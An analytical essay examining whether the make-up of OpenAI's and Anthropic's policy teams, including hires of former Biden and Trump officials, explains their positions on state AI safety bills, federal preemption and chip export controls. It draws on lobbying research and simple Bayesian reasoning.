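# Whether policy-team composition explains frontier AI labs' positions on regulation

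## What are AI companies' policy teams, and which positions are in dispute?

Frontier labs are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. As governments have begun to write rules for them, these companies have built up policy teams to deal with governments and have recruited many former officials and political operatives to work in them. Over the same years, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken sharper and often opposite positions on regulation. The companies' hiring may explain their positions, but judging whether it does requires knowing what these staff do and what the disagreements are about.

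### What a policy team does

A policy team is the staff who decide, write and argue for the positions a company takes with governments. Companies often call it global affairs or public policy. Some members lobby by meeting legislators and their aides, explaining what the company wants from a bill and suggesting wording. Others write comments, which are formal replies to an agency that plans a rule or asks the public for advice. Staff also draft the company's position, which can mean getting lawyers, engineers and the chief executive to agree on it. Communications staff then turn it into blog posts, speeches and interviews. Policy researchers work on longer-term questions, such as how a government could test a model for dangerous abilities, sometimes without a particular bill in mind.

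The leaders of these teams combine lobbying, written comment and press work. In a March 2025 interview, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer described a visit to the White House the week before and many meetings with Trump administration officials. Lehane also explained the requests in a memo that OpenAI was sending to the White House. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), and in the first quarter of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more on federal lobbying than ever before.

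A policy team's composition is the mix of its members' backgrounds. Former officials, in the strict sense, have held government posts, and may have written or enforced the kind of rule the company now faces. People often use the term for anyone on such a team with a past in politics, which hides some large differences. Campaign operatives know how to win votes through polling, advertising, building coalitions and attacking opponents. Career lobbyists have represented clients, perhaps in several industries, and companies hire them for their contacts and their knowledge of procedure. Policy researchers come from universities, think tanks or the labs themselves, usually with worked-out views on a subject such as chips or model testing. One person may have held several of these roles.

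The labels matter because people with different backgrounds could plausibly influence a company in different ways. Someone who spent years on chip controls in government probably already has opinions about them. A campaign operative may have none but be very good at defending whatever the company decides. The phrase "revolving door" refers to people moving between government posts and the companies that government regulates or buys from, so it properly applies only to those who have held such posts.

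### The state safety bills

Much of the public disagreement is over three state bills. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for dangerous abilities. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026 they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a company for releasing a model that was too dangerous, as well as for failing to publish its plans.

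SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, is mostly about disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what legislators left out of this second attempt, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the yearly audits. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model before deploying it and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

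New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047, with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She wrote that the bill as drafted would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the final version in March 2026. It largely follows SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes some remaining differences: New York lets a state regulator write further rules, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and has no whistleblower protections.

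The figures below, from the Future of Privacy Forum, Davis Polk and the text of SB 1047, show roughly how much the bills changed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act before amendment | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that spend at least $100 million on computing | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
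| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Highest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A company that opposed SB 1047 and then supported SB 53 may therefore have wanted a disclosure law all along.

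### Federal preemption and the moratorium

Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can do this by passing a statute, under the supremacy clause of the US Constitution. The lawyer Oliver Roberts, who favours preemption, warned in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) that how far it should extend would be as contentious as whether to have it. Congress could override every state law that touches AI, or only those on training and testing frontier models, leaving states free to regulate uses such as AI in job interviews.

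"Preemption" also covers two different policies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes it as replacing state laws with national standards, but Congress can also forbid states to regulate without replacing their laws. The 2025 proposal was a moratorium of the second kind. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) analyzes the clause, which would have stopped states and cities from regulating AI models and systems for ten years. It passed the House as part of President Trump's budget bill and was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

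The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that several Republican senators objected to the moratorium because they feared deepfakes and job losses and thought it infringed on states' rights. Negotiators tried a five-year version that exempted some state laws, but that deal fell apart during the all-night voting session, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

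Federal efforts to block state AI laws continued. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against such laws, and the Justice Department then set up a task force to challenge them in court (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability without creating a new regulator, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*.

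Other proposals combine preemption with substantive federal duties. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* covers a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states from regulating model development for three years. A Senate draft goes further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). So we learn little from a company's support for preemption unless we also know which federal rules, if any, it would accept in exchange.

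### Chip export controls and the Diffusion Rule

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or AI models abroad. Frontier labs mostly buy their chips, so they are concerned with how much computing power their Chinese rivals can get and where the labs can build their own data centers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the US has tightened them since 2018 and how companies have adapted. After the bureau restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in 2022, Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections between chips. The bureau restricted those too, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20.

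Chips can also reach China through other countries. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to address this with the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close US partners could buy chips freely. China, Russia, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, were each limited to about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, though approved companies had ways to get more. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts the cost of that many chips at roughly $1.25 billion and notes that the allowance would shrink in practice as newer chips became more powerful. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, the learned numbers that make a model work.

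The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the rule burdensome for companies and damaging to relations with the dozens of countries in its middle tier (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In August, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 chip in China in return for 15% of the proceeds.

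Policy has since tightened again somewhat. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November 2026 rule that restricts sales to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licenses for sales to five others, including Malaysia and Singapore. Congress may add further restrictions. *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026) reported that three chip measures were candidates for the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by early December party leaders had agreed to include three chip-export bills, one of which would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

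### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan is the Trump administration's July 2025 AI strategy. An executive order that January called for a plan to keep the US ahead in AI and remove burdens on the private sector, and the White House took public comments until March. The plan is not a law, but the comments are useful evidence because the companies were answering the same request at about the same time. They were also writing for a new administration that had already said what it wanted to hear about, which gave them all a reason to adjust their language, whoever was on their staff.

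### Positions, arguments and what staff might explain

A position is what a company asks a government to do or not to do, and an argument is the reason it gives. For example, OpenAI's position in its comments on the Action Plan was that the federal government should preempt state AI laws. Its argument was that hundreds of state bills could slow American companies and weaken the country's lead over China.

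A company's policy position and its argument for that position can change independently. OpenAI could have cited compliance costs instead of China and still asked for preemption. The same argument can also support opposite positions. In the debate over chip export controls, for example, both sides appeal to competition with China. The Congressional Research Service records that some people want looser controls so that China keeps depending on American suppliers, while others want tight controls because American chips fill gaps in what China can make. When a company starts talking about China, one therefore still has to check whether it is asking for anything new.

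The claim that staff explain a lab's positions can mean three things. The strongest is that staff change what the company wants. For example, a former export-control official might join a lab and convince its chief executive that chip sales to China are dangerous, leading the lab to ask for controls it would not otherwise have asked for.

A more modest claim is that staff change only how the company argues and campaigns. On this view, the lab would have opposed a given bill anyway, but a new head of policy talks about jobs and China instead of catastrophic risk, brings in more lobbyists or pays for advertising. These changes can greatly affect a bill's chances, but they don't explain why the company opposed it.

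Or the company may hire people because of what it already wants. A lab that has decided to seek preemption will look for people who know Congress, and a lab that favors chip controls will want to hire the officials who wrote them. This would be reverse causation, where the position explains the staff. Hires and positions would then match just as well even if the new staff had never changed anyone's mind, so a match alone doesn't show that staff shape positions.

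## What would show that staff change a company's position?

Showing that staff change a company's position requires evidence that would look different if the company had instead chosen staff to fit its position. Researchers who study lobbying in older industries have found ways to separate cause from coincidence, but most of them asked how much lobbyists are worth to the people who pay them, and only a few have asked whether lobbyists change what those people want.

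### What a lobbyist's connections are worth

A senator's former staffer may earn well as a lobbyist because of whom they know, or because they are able and understand how Congress works. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two explanations by tracking such lobbyists' revenue when their former senator leaves office, since the lobbyist then loses a connection but knows as much as before. Revenue fell by 24% immediately and stayed lower for a long time, and the drop was larger if the senator had been a senior one.

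*The Power of K Street*, in which Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen describe an earlier version of the work, puts the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. They also considered whether weaker staffers might have worked for politicians whose careers were already fading. If so, revenue should have fallen gradually, but it dropped sharply when the politician left.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaigns, and as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When a politician moved to a new congressional committee, connected lobbyists tended to start working on that committee's subjects. Lobbyists whom clients valued only for their expertise would have had little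 reason to switch subjects.

Outside lobbying firms have to report what their clients pay, so Bertrand and colleagues could also compare prices. Having a relevant expert on the team added 3 to 5% to the price of an otherwise similar job, and someone with a relevant connection added 8 to 10%. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 10 to 20% when former congressional officials joined them without registering as lobbyists.

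These are good studies, but they don't show that lobbyists change their clients' aims. A company that wants a tax break will pay more for a lobbyist who can reach the committee's chair, and it will still want the same tax break afterwards. If clients leave a lobbyist as soon as the senator retires, they were probably paying for access rather than advice on what to ask for. The price comparison also covers only outside firms, while a frontier lab's policy team consists of employees.

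Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists with ties to a party earned more when that party was in power. We should therefore expect companies, including the AI labs, to hire more Republicans after Republicans win an election, even if their policy goals haven't changed.

### Whether staff change what a company wants

Martin (1995), in *Nature or Nurture?*, asked why American companies disagreed about national health reform. Rising health costs heavily burdened many of them, but Martin argued that economic interest alone could not explain their different responses. Their responses also depended on whether they had their own policy experts, whether they belonged to policy groups with other companies, and what earlier policies had left in place. Martin thought the experts influenced how managers understood and acted on economic concerns, but did not override those concerns.

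*Business Is Not an Interest Group* (Hart 2003) describes Martin's later interviews with corporate managers. Companies with more policy expertise tended to depart from the conservative line that dominated business opinion on social policy. Their experts could better estimate what a proposal would cost and whether it would pass. A government affairs office was also more likely to be heard if it reported directly to the chief executive than if it went through the general counsel.

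Causation could run the other way, because a company that was open to health reform might have hired more policy experts. But many of Martin's experts were human resources managers, whose departments had grown up to run employee health insurance, and companies had mostly not hired them to take a side on national reform. Their influence is therefore easier to believe than that of a policy chief whom a lab hires during a fight over a bill.

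Benefits managers' influence also had limits. According to The American Prospect, they helped persuade companies to consider national health insurance, but the major business groups later backed away from reform. At least some of the managers were presumably still at their companies when that happened.

Hart gives another case, from Edward Parson's research on the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Groups of manufacturing experts from several companies worked out how far industry could cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and they estimated much larger cuts than their employers had expected. The experts then championed the new policy inside their companies and helped them meet or beat the estimates. The companies cared about cost throughout, but the experts changed how much the companies thought the policy would cost. Something similar could happen at a lab if its researchers found that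 a safety test was cheaper than the executives had feared.

Lobbyists may also get their way because their employers don't monitor them closely. Rogan Kersh (2002), whose work Hart summarizes, followed eleven business lobbyists and concluded that "most clients know little of Washington activity and decisions". The lobbyists could do as they pleased most of the time, either by keeping their bosses uninformed or by persuading them that the lobbyists knew best. This contradicts the usual view among political scientists that lobbyists faithfully carry out their employers' wishes. But Kersh followed only eleven people, and Hart leaves open whether the finding applies more widely. It also depends on a chief executive who pays little attention to politics, which is hard to say of the people who run OpenAI or Anthropic.

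Drutman (2015), in *The Business of America is Lobbying*, argues that lobbyists create demand for their own work. Managers depend on lobbyists for political information, and lobbyists use that information to argue for more lobbying. Much of the evidence is in an earlier paper with the same title (Drutman 2012), which combines interviews with 60 lobbyists and the lobbying histories of S&P 500 companies from 1981 to 2005. In a typical year, about 97% of companies with a Washington lobbyist still had one the following year. In three of the four industries Drutman examined closely, lobbying after 1996 tended to be higher when Congress held fewer hearings about the industry, so companies were not simply reacting to government attention.

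This mostly concerns how much companies lobby, not which side they take. The two overlap somewhat, though. Drutman found that companies that had mainly wanted government to leave them alone came to see it as a source of help and started asking for new laws that suited them. Similarly, a lab with a large policy team might end up taking positions on subjects it would otherwise have ignored.

Executives' backgrounds might matter as well as those of staff. In 1984 the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed that executives interpret events through their own experience, so the careers and education of a company's top managers partly predict its choices. A head of policy may belong to that top group, but the theory applies at least as well to the chief executive. Hart notes that a company's positions are most likely to reflect the chief executive's own when the company is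 small, family-owned or still run by its founder. A leader's preferences can also outlast the leader. In the 1970s IBM's chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., banned corporate political contributions, and in 2000 IBM was still one of nine Fortune 100 companies that had no political action committee and gave no unrestricted money to parties.

A company can also influence the people it hires. Tyllström (2019), in *More Than a Revolving Door*, interviewed 25 people who had moved between politics and corporate lobbying and found that the move changed how they thought and acted. If a former official defends a lab's position after a year there, that is weak evidence of what they believed when they joined. Their speeches, articles and votes from before the job are much better evidence.

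None of these studies is about AI companies, and the labs are a mixture of the types the studies describe. OpenAI and Anthropic still have founders as chief executives, but they also have large and growing policy teams. The research therefore applies only by analogy, but it suggests looking for staff influence mainly on technical subjects where the leaders had no firm view.

### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

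If staff explain a company's position, the company would have asked for something else with different staff. Nobody can observe that directly, but the staffing explanation and its four main rivals lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | Timing | Two companies with similar staff | A position that moves while the staff stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing: new staff persuade the company | The position changes after they arrive, on subjects they work on | They take similar positions | Unexpected, unless existing staff have gained influence |
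| Reverse causation: the company hires people who fit its position | The company holds the position before the hire | They take similar positions, because each hired to match | Expected, with suitable hires to follow |
| Commercial interest | The position changes when products, costs, customers or rivals change | They differ if their businesses differ | Expected if the business has changed |
| Leaders' views | The position matches what the leaders said earlier, or changes when they do | They differ if their leaders differ | Expected if the leaders have changed their minds |
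| Change of government | Staff and positions both change around an election, at several companies | They move in the same direction, as do companies with different staff | Expected soon after an election |

Companies with similar staff would tend to take similar positions whether staff shape those positions or companies hire people who already agree with them, so only timing can separate the two explanations. But dates can mislead, because a company may settle on a position months before publishing it, and a new employee may have advised the company for a while before joining. A position that appears a week after a hire is therefore weak evidence that the hire caused it. Stronger evidence would be the company adopting an unusual, detailed proposal that it had never mentioned and that the new employee had published years earlier.

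Comparing companies is useful when they make similar hires but take opposite positions. If two labs each recruited officials from the same administration and then disagreed about chip exports, that shared background could not explain the disagreement. A researcher would still need to check that the officials were alike in other relevant ways, since one might have written export rules while the other handled the press.

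When a company's position appears to change while its staff stay, the company may have kept the same position and responded to bills as different as SB 1047 and SB 53. Companies also adjust to defeat. Hart describes research by Sandra Suarez on drug companies that fought over tax breaks in Puerto Rico for two decades. They tended to keep their strategy after a good result and change it after a bad one. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, a lab could have started asking for less with the same staff and aims.

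Departures may be even more informative than arrivals. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimated what a connection was worth by studying lobbyists who lost it, and a similar study could look at policy chiefs who leave a lab for personal reasons. If the company soon drops a position the chief had championed, while its business and leaders stay the same, that is fairly strong evidence that the chief had influence. If the company keeps the position, the chief may have had little influence, or may have convinced everyone else before leaving.

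Several of these explanations can be true together. An election might lead a company to hire a new policy chief, who then persuades it to adopt a different argument. The choice of chief still made a difference if another candidate would have argued for something else.

### How much should an earlier argument count?

Suppose a lab hires a new head of policy and soon afterwards argues that state AI laws would help China. An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the new hire brought this argument to the lab. The observer then finds the same argument in the lab's documents from a year before the hire. How far should the observer lower the 50% estimate?

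That depends on how likely such a find would be in each case. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| | If the hire brought the argument | If the hire did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the argument in earlier documents | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of not finding it | 90% | 40% |

The 10% is above zero because there could be a passing mention that nobody at the company followed up. The other figure is only 60% because companies don't publish all their views.

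Among 200 such companies, the hire would be responsible for the argument at 100. The search would find an earlier version of the argument at 10 of those 100 and at 60 of the other 100. The hire would therefore be responsible at only 10 of the 70 companies with an earlier version, so finding one should lower the observer's belief from 50% to about 14%.

The same calculation in terms of odds is Bayes' rule:

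odds after the search = odds before the search × (10% ÷ 60%)

Even odds on the staffing explanation become 1 to 6. Someone who began 80% confident in it would end at 40%, and someone who began at 20% would end at 4%.

Finding no earlier version would be weaker evidence, and it would suggest that the hire was responsible. Of the 130 companies with no earlier version, the hire was responsible in 90, or 69%. The observer's belief that the hire was responsible would therefore rise by 19 points, compared with a fall of 36 points if the search found an earlier version.

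The result depends on the assumed percentages. If the new policy chief had already been advising the company informally, an earlier version of the argument would be less surprising. Raising its probability from 10% to 30% would leave the observer's belief at 33% instead of 14%. The result also depends on the exact claim. If the claim is only that the hire turned a minor argument into the company's main one, we would expect to find an earlier mention. If we put the chance of finding one at 50%, belief in this more modest claim falls only from 50% to 45%. Testing it would require comparing how often and how prominently the company used the argument before and after the hire.

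The same arithmetic applies to a match between staff and positions. If a match is 80% likely both when staff shape a company's position and when the position shapes whom it hires, finding a match multiplies the odds by 80% ÷ 80%, which is 1, so they don't change.

### The trouble with a handful of companies

Bertrand and colleagues could compare prices across more than 190,000 lobbying reports, but there are so few frontier labs that chance alone can produce an impressive pattern. If staff had no influence, and each lab's position had a 50% chance of suiting its new policy chief's background, three out of three labs would still match one time in eight. The chance of five out of five matching would be about 3%.

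Even this is too generous, because the labs are not independent of one another. They respond to the same bills and elections, recruit from the same small pool of people and watch what their rivals do. They also differ in more than their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have different leaders and businesses too, so any of these differences could explain a disagreement between them.

With only a few companies to study, it helps to follow each one over time. A lab's founders and main products are often the same a few months before and after a hire, which rules out some other explanations for a change in position. Researchers can also compare a lab's positions on different subjects. If a lab hires a former chip-control official, any influence should show up much more in its position on chips than in its position on whistleblower protections. If both positions change at the same time,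 the cause is probably something broader than the hire.

If two labs had truly similar staff but opposite positions, that would be enough to show that staff background does not by itself determine a company's position. Measuring how much influence staff have on average would take more than a few such cases.

Studying more companies would help, and so would better records. Hart points out that lobbyists' independence is hard to establish because they leave little in writing and everyone involved has an interest in saying that the lobbyists follow instructions. A dated internal memo in which a policy chief persuades a reluctant chief executive to adopt a new position would be stronger evidence than data on several more companies.

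## Whom have the companies hired, and do similar hires go with similar positions?

The best available count of former officials at AI companies comes from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence over US government appointments. On August 3, 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior Biden administration officials who had gone to work in the AI industry. By August 12 the total had passed 100, according to the group's newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). The newsletter counted 22 at OpenAI, more than at any other company, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta.

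To build the list, the group's researchers searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They defined the industry broadly, to include chip makers, defense contractors, consultancies, lobbying groups and venture capital firms as well as AI developers. The total of about 100 therefore covers the whole industry, and only the figures for individual companies are useful for studying the labs.

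### Do more Biden officials mean more support for regulation?

In March 2026 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. It fits a familiar story that Democrats who wanted to regulate AI from the White House moved to a lab and kept pushing for regulation there.

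OpenAI has hired more of these people than Anthropic has, but it has pushed harder for federal preemption. If such hires led companies to favor regulation, OpenAI should want it at least as much as Anthropic does. In the 2025 fight over the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, OpenAI and Google argued for the moratorium and Anthropic against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The Revolving Door Project's newsletter describes OpenAI as still pushing aggressively for preemption in 2026.

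Support for preemption does not simply rise or fall with the number of former Biden officials a company has hired. The company with 22 supported preemption, and the one with 14 opposed it. Meta, which has the fewest at 9, supported it and made the moratorium a priority.

Sacks could still be right about Biden's *AI* staff, who were the subject of the post. They are a small part of any list of senior officials, so a lab could have fewer Biden officials overall but more of those who had worked on AI. The Daily Beast names several people at Anthropic who had dealt with AI or technology in the Biden White House, including Tarun Chhabra, Elizabeth Kelly and Ben Buchanan, who advises the company.

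The dates are a bigger difficulty, because the Senate voted on the moratorium in July 2025 and the count describes August 2026. Anyone who joined OpenAI in the spring of 2026 can't have helped set its position a year earlier. At least some of Anthropic's hires came before the vote. Kelly joined in March 2025, and The Information reported that the company hired several former Biden staffers early that year. A proper comparison would need the number of officials at each company when it took its position.

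The officials' areas of expertise also matter. The newsletter names Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz at OpenAI, who came from the Commerce Department office that subsidizes chip factories, and Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker, who came from defense posts. Anthropic's list includes Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, all from the National Security Council. None of those jobs had much to do with whether California may regulate AI developers. If these people have changed their employers' positions, it is more likely on chips, data centers or military use.

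The two labs do resemble each other on some of those subjects. Both have agreements for federal agencies to use their models, and both have asked the government to approve data centers faster. Similar hires may therefore go with similar positions, at least on the subjects the hires know, but the labs would probably agree even without any former officials, because a company that needs enormous data centers will want quick permits whoever works there.

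### What the count leaves out

The Revolving Door Project openly wants a future Democratic administration to refuse jobs, above all in AI policy and procurement, to people who have worked for the AI industry. It therefore has a reason to search hard and count generously. This would distort the comparison between companies only if the researchers searched harder at one than at another, and nothing suggests that they did. The Project's work has small errors, but they wouldn't close a gap of eight. For example, a heading gives three Biden officials for the defense contractor Palantir, while the paragraph below it gives two.

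A more serious limit is that many of the jobs are outside policy. Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, heads Anthropic's work for federal civilian agencies, which are its customers. Mulligan runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Steven Schram, once at the State Department, manages a child safety project at Meta. Selling to the government is a different job from deciding which policies to ask it for, though colleagues may well ask such people how officials in Washington will view a proposal.

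The tracker also covers only the Biden administration. Ann O'Leary, a Democrat with long political experience, became OpenAI's vice president of global policy in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) describes her work in Governor Newsom's office and on Hillary Clinton's campaign. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, worked in the Obama administration. Based on those backgrounds alone, the tracker would count neither woman, though each probably has more say over her company's positions than most of the people it does count.

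The count also excludes career lobbyists unless they served under Biden. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, and compared the company's approach to a political campaign. In a fight over preemption, a lobbyist who has spent years opposing state privacy laws may be more useful than someone who ran a chip subsidy program.

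The order of the two labs reverses when they are compared by lobbying spending, so which one looks more political depends on the measure. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. Anthropic's spending also rose much faster. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, it went from $360,000 to $1.6 million, while OpenAI's went from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

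### Counts and shares

Larger companies usually hire more former officials because they hire more people of every kind. It therefore makes sense to divide the number of former officials by the number of employees, which can change the order of these two labs.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which takes the figure from the company's registration filing. Its 14 Biden officials are therefore about 2.6 of every thousand employees. OpenAI's rate can't be calculated as precisely because its headcount is available only as a range of 5,001 to 10,000, from the job board Simplify's *Head of Global Affairs*.

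| | Employees | Biden officials | Per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 14 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI, bottom of the range | 5,001 | 22 | 4.4 |
| OpenAI, middle of the range | 7,500 | 22 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI, top of the range | 10,000 | 22 | 2.2 |

Biden officials make up a larger share of OpenAI's staff than of Anthropic's if OpenAI has fewer than about 8,300 employees (22 × 5,300 ÷ 14), and a smaller share if it has more. The size range on a job board is too broad to show which is true.

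The share of a lab's policy team that comes from government is more useful than the share of all its employees, because most employees have nothing to do with its policy. Calculating that share requires knowing the size of the team, and the companies have said little about this. OpenAI's global affairs team grew from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 in 2024, with a plan to reach 50 by the end of that year, according to Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*. Anthropic announced in early 2026 that it was tripling its policy team and opening a permanent Washington office, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, but tripling could mean growing from 10 people to 30 or from 40 to 120.

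The comparison could depend heavily on the size of each policy team and on how many of the Biden officials work on policy. To illustrate with invented numbers, if OpenAI's policy team had 100 people and Anthropic's had 50, and every Biden official in the count worked on policy, the officials would make up 22% of OpenAI's team and 28% of Anthropic's. If instead half of OpenAI's 22 sold to the government or did other work, while 12 of Anthropic's 14 were on the policy team, the shares would be 11% and 24%. Anthropic's share would then be more than twice OpenAI's, even though it has fewer Biden officials. With different guesses, OpenAI would have the higher share.

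The count is therefore weak evidence against the story Sacks told. It shows that a lab can employ many senior Democrats and still campaign for preemption, but it can't establish that OpenAI's policy team is more Democratic than Anthropic's. If Anthropic's team is more Democratic, Sacks's story could still be true.

It also matters who on a team decides. Until early 2026, Anthropic's head of policy was Jack Clark, one of its founders, and a founder can presumably overrule former officials, however many the team has. Employees' politics can also differ from their company's. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI employees' political donations favored Anthropic's side of the argument over AI. Most of those donors were probably engineers and researchers rather than policy staff, but if general staff opinion set OpenAI's position,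 that position would be different.

### Officials from the Trump administrations

Both labs have also hired from the other party. Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese press report from October, counted at least two former Trump officials whom Anthropic had appointed that year and at least three at OpenAI.

Two former White House officials have joined Anthropic. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined its board in February, and Sihao Huang, who led the AI team at the White House science office, came in September to run its strategy for computing power. OpenAI hired Thomas Lind, who had worked on AI policy for the National Cyber Director, to deal with cybersecurity and strategic risk. Lind had been planning to leave the government since at least June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). OpenAI also hired Dean Ball, who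 had helped shape the administration's early AI policies, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

Combined with the August tracker, these figures suggest that the two companies have a similar party mix among their former officials. At OpenAI, 3 of 25 (12%) came from a Trump administration, compared with 2 of 16 (12.5%) at Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because the Revolving Door Project searched systematically for Biden officials, whereas the October figures are minimums from a news report. One more Trump official at Anthropic would raise its share to 18%. But there is no sign that one lab is Democratic and the other Republican, so party background alone can't easily explain why they took opposite sides on the moratorium.

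The large Democratic majority at both companies may reflect who was looking for work more than whom the companies preferred. The Biden administration ended in January 2025, just as the labs were expanding, and its political appointees all needed new jobs at once. The Revolving Door Project adds that cuts to the civil service may have pushed out career officials who had meant to stay. Trump's officials had only just started. By 2026 some were ready to leave, and the labs began to hire them.

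### Does hiring follow the government in power?

The research on lobbying gave reason to expect the labs to hire more Republicans after a Republican victory. Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security quoted by Eastmoney, thinks they are doing this. She said the labs know that the administration can help or hurt them through purchasing, export controls and other means, and that the others learned from Anthropic's troubles that good relations with the White House are worth having.

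If so, an election changes the companies' staff and may also change their positions. Anthropic is the better case for studying whether positions change, because it had the worse relationship with the administration and so had more reason to adjust.

Anthropic's earlier hires from the Biden administration had annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. In June 2025, after months of searching, the company was close to giving its top government relations job to a Republican, according to The Information. After more internal discussion, it called off the hire and promoted Heck instead. Clark later said that Anthropic was bringing in someone else, who would report to Heck, as its main contact in Washington, but would not say which party the person belonged to.

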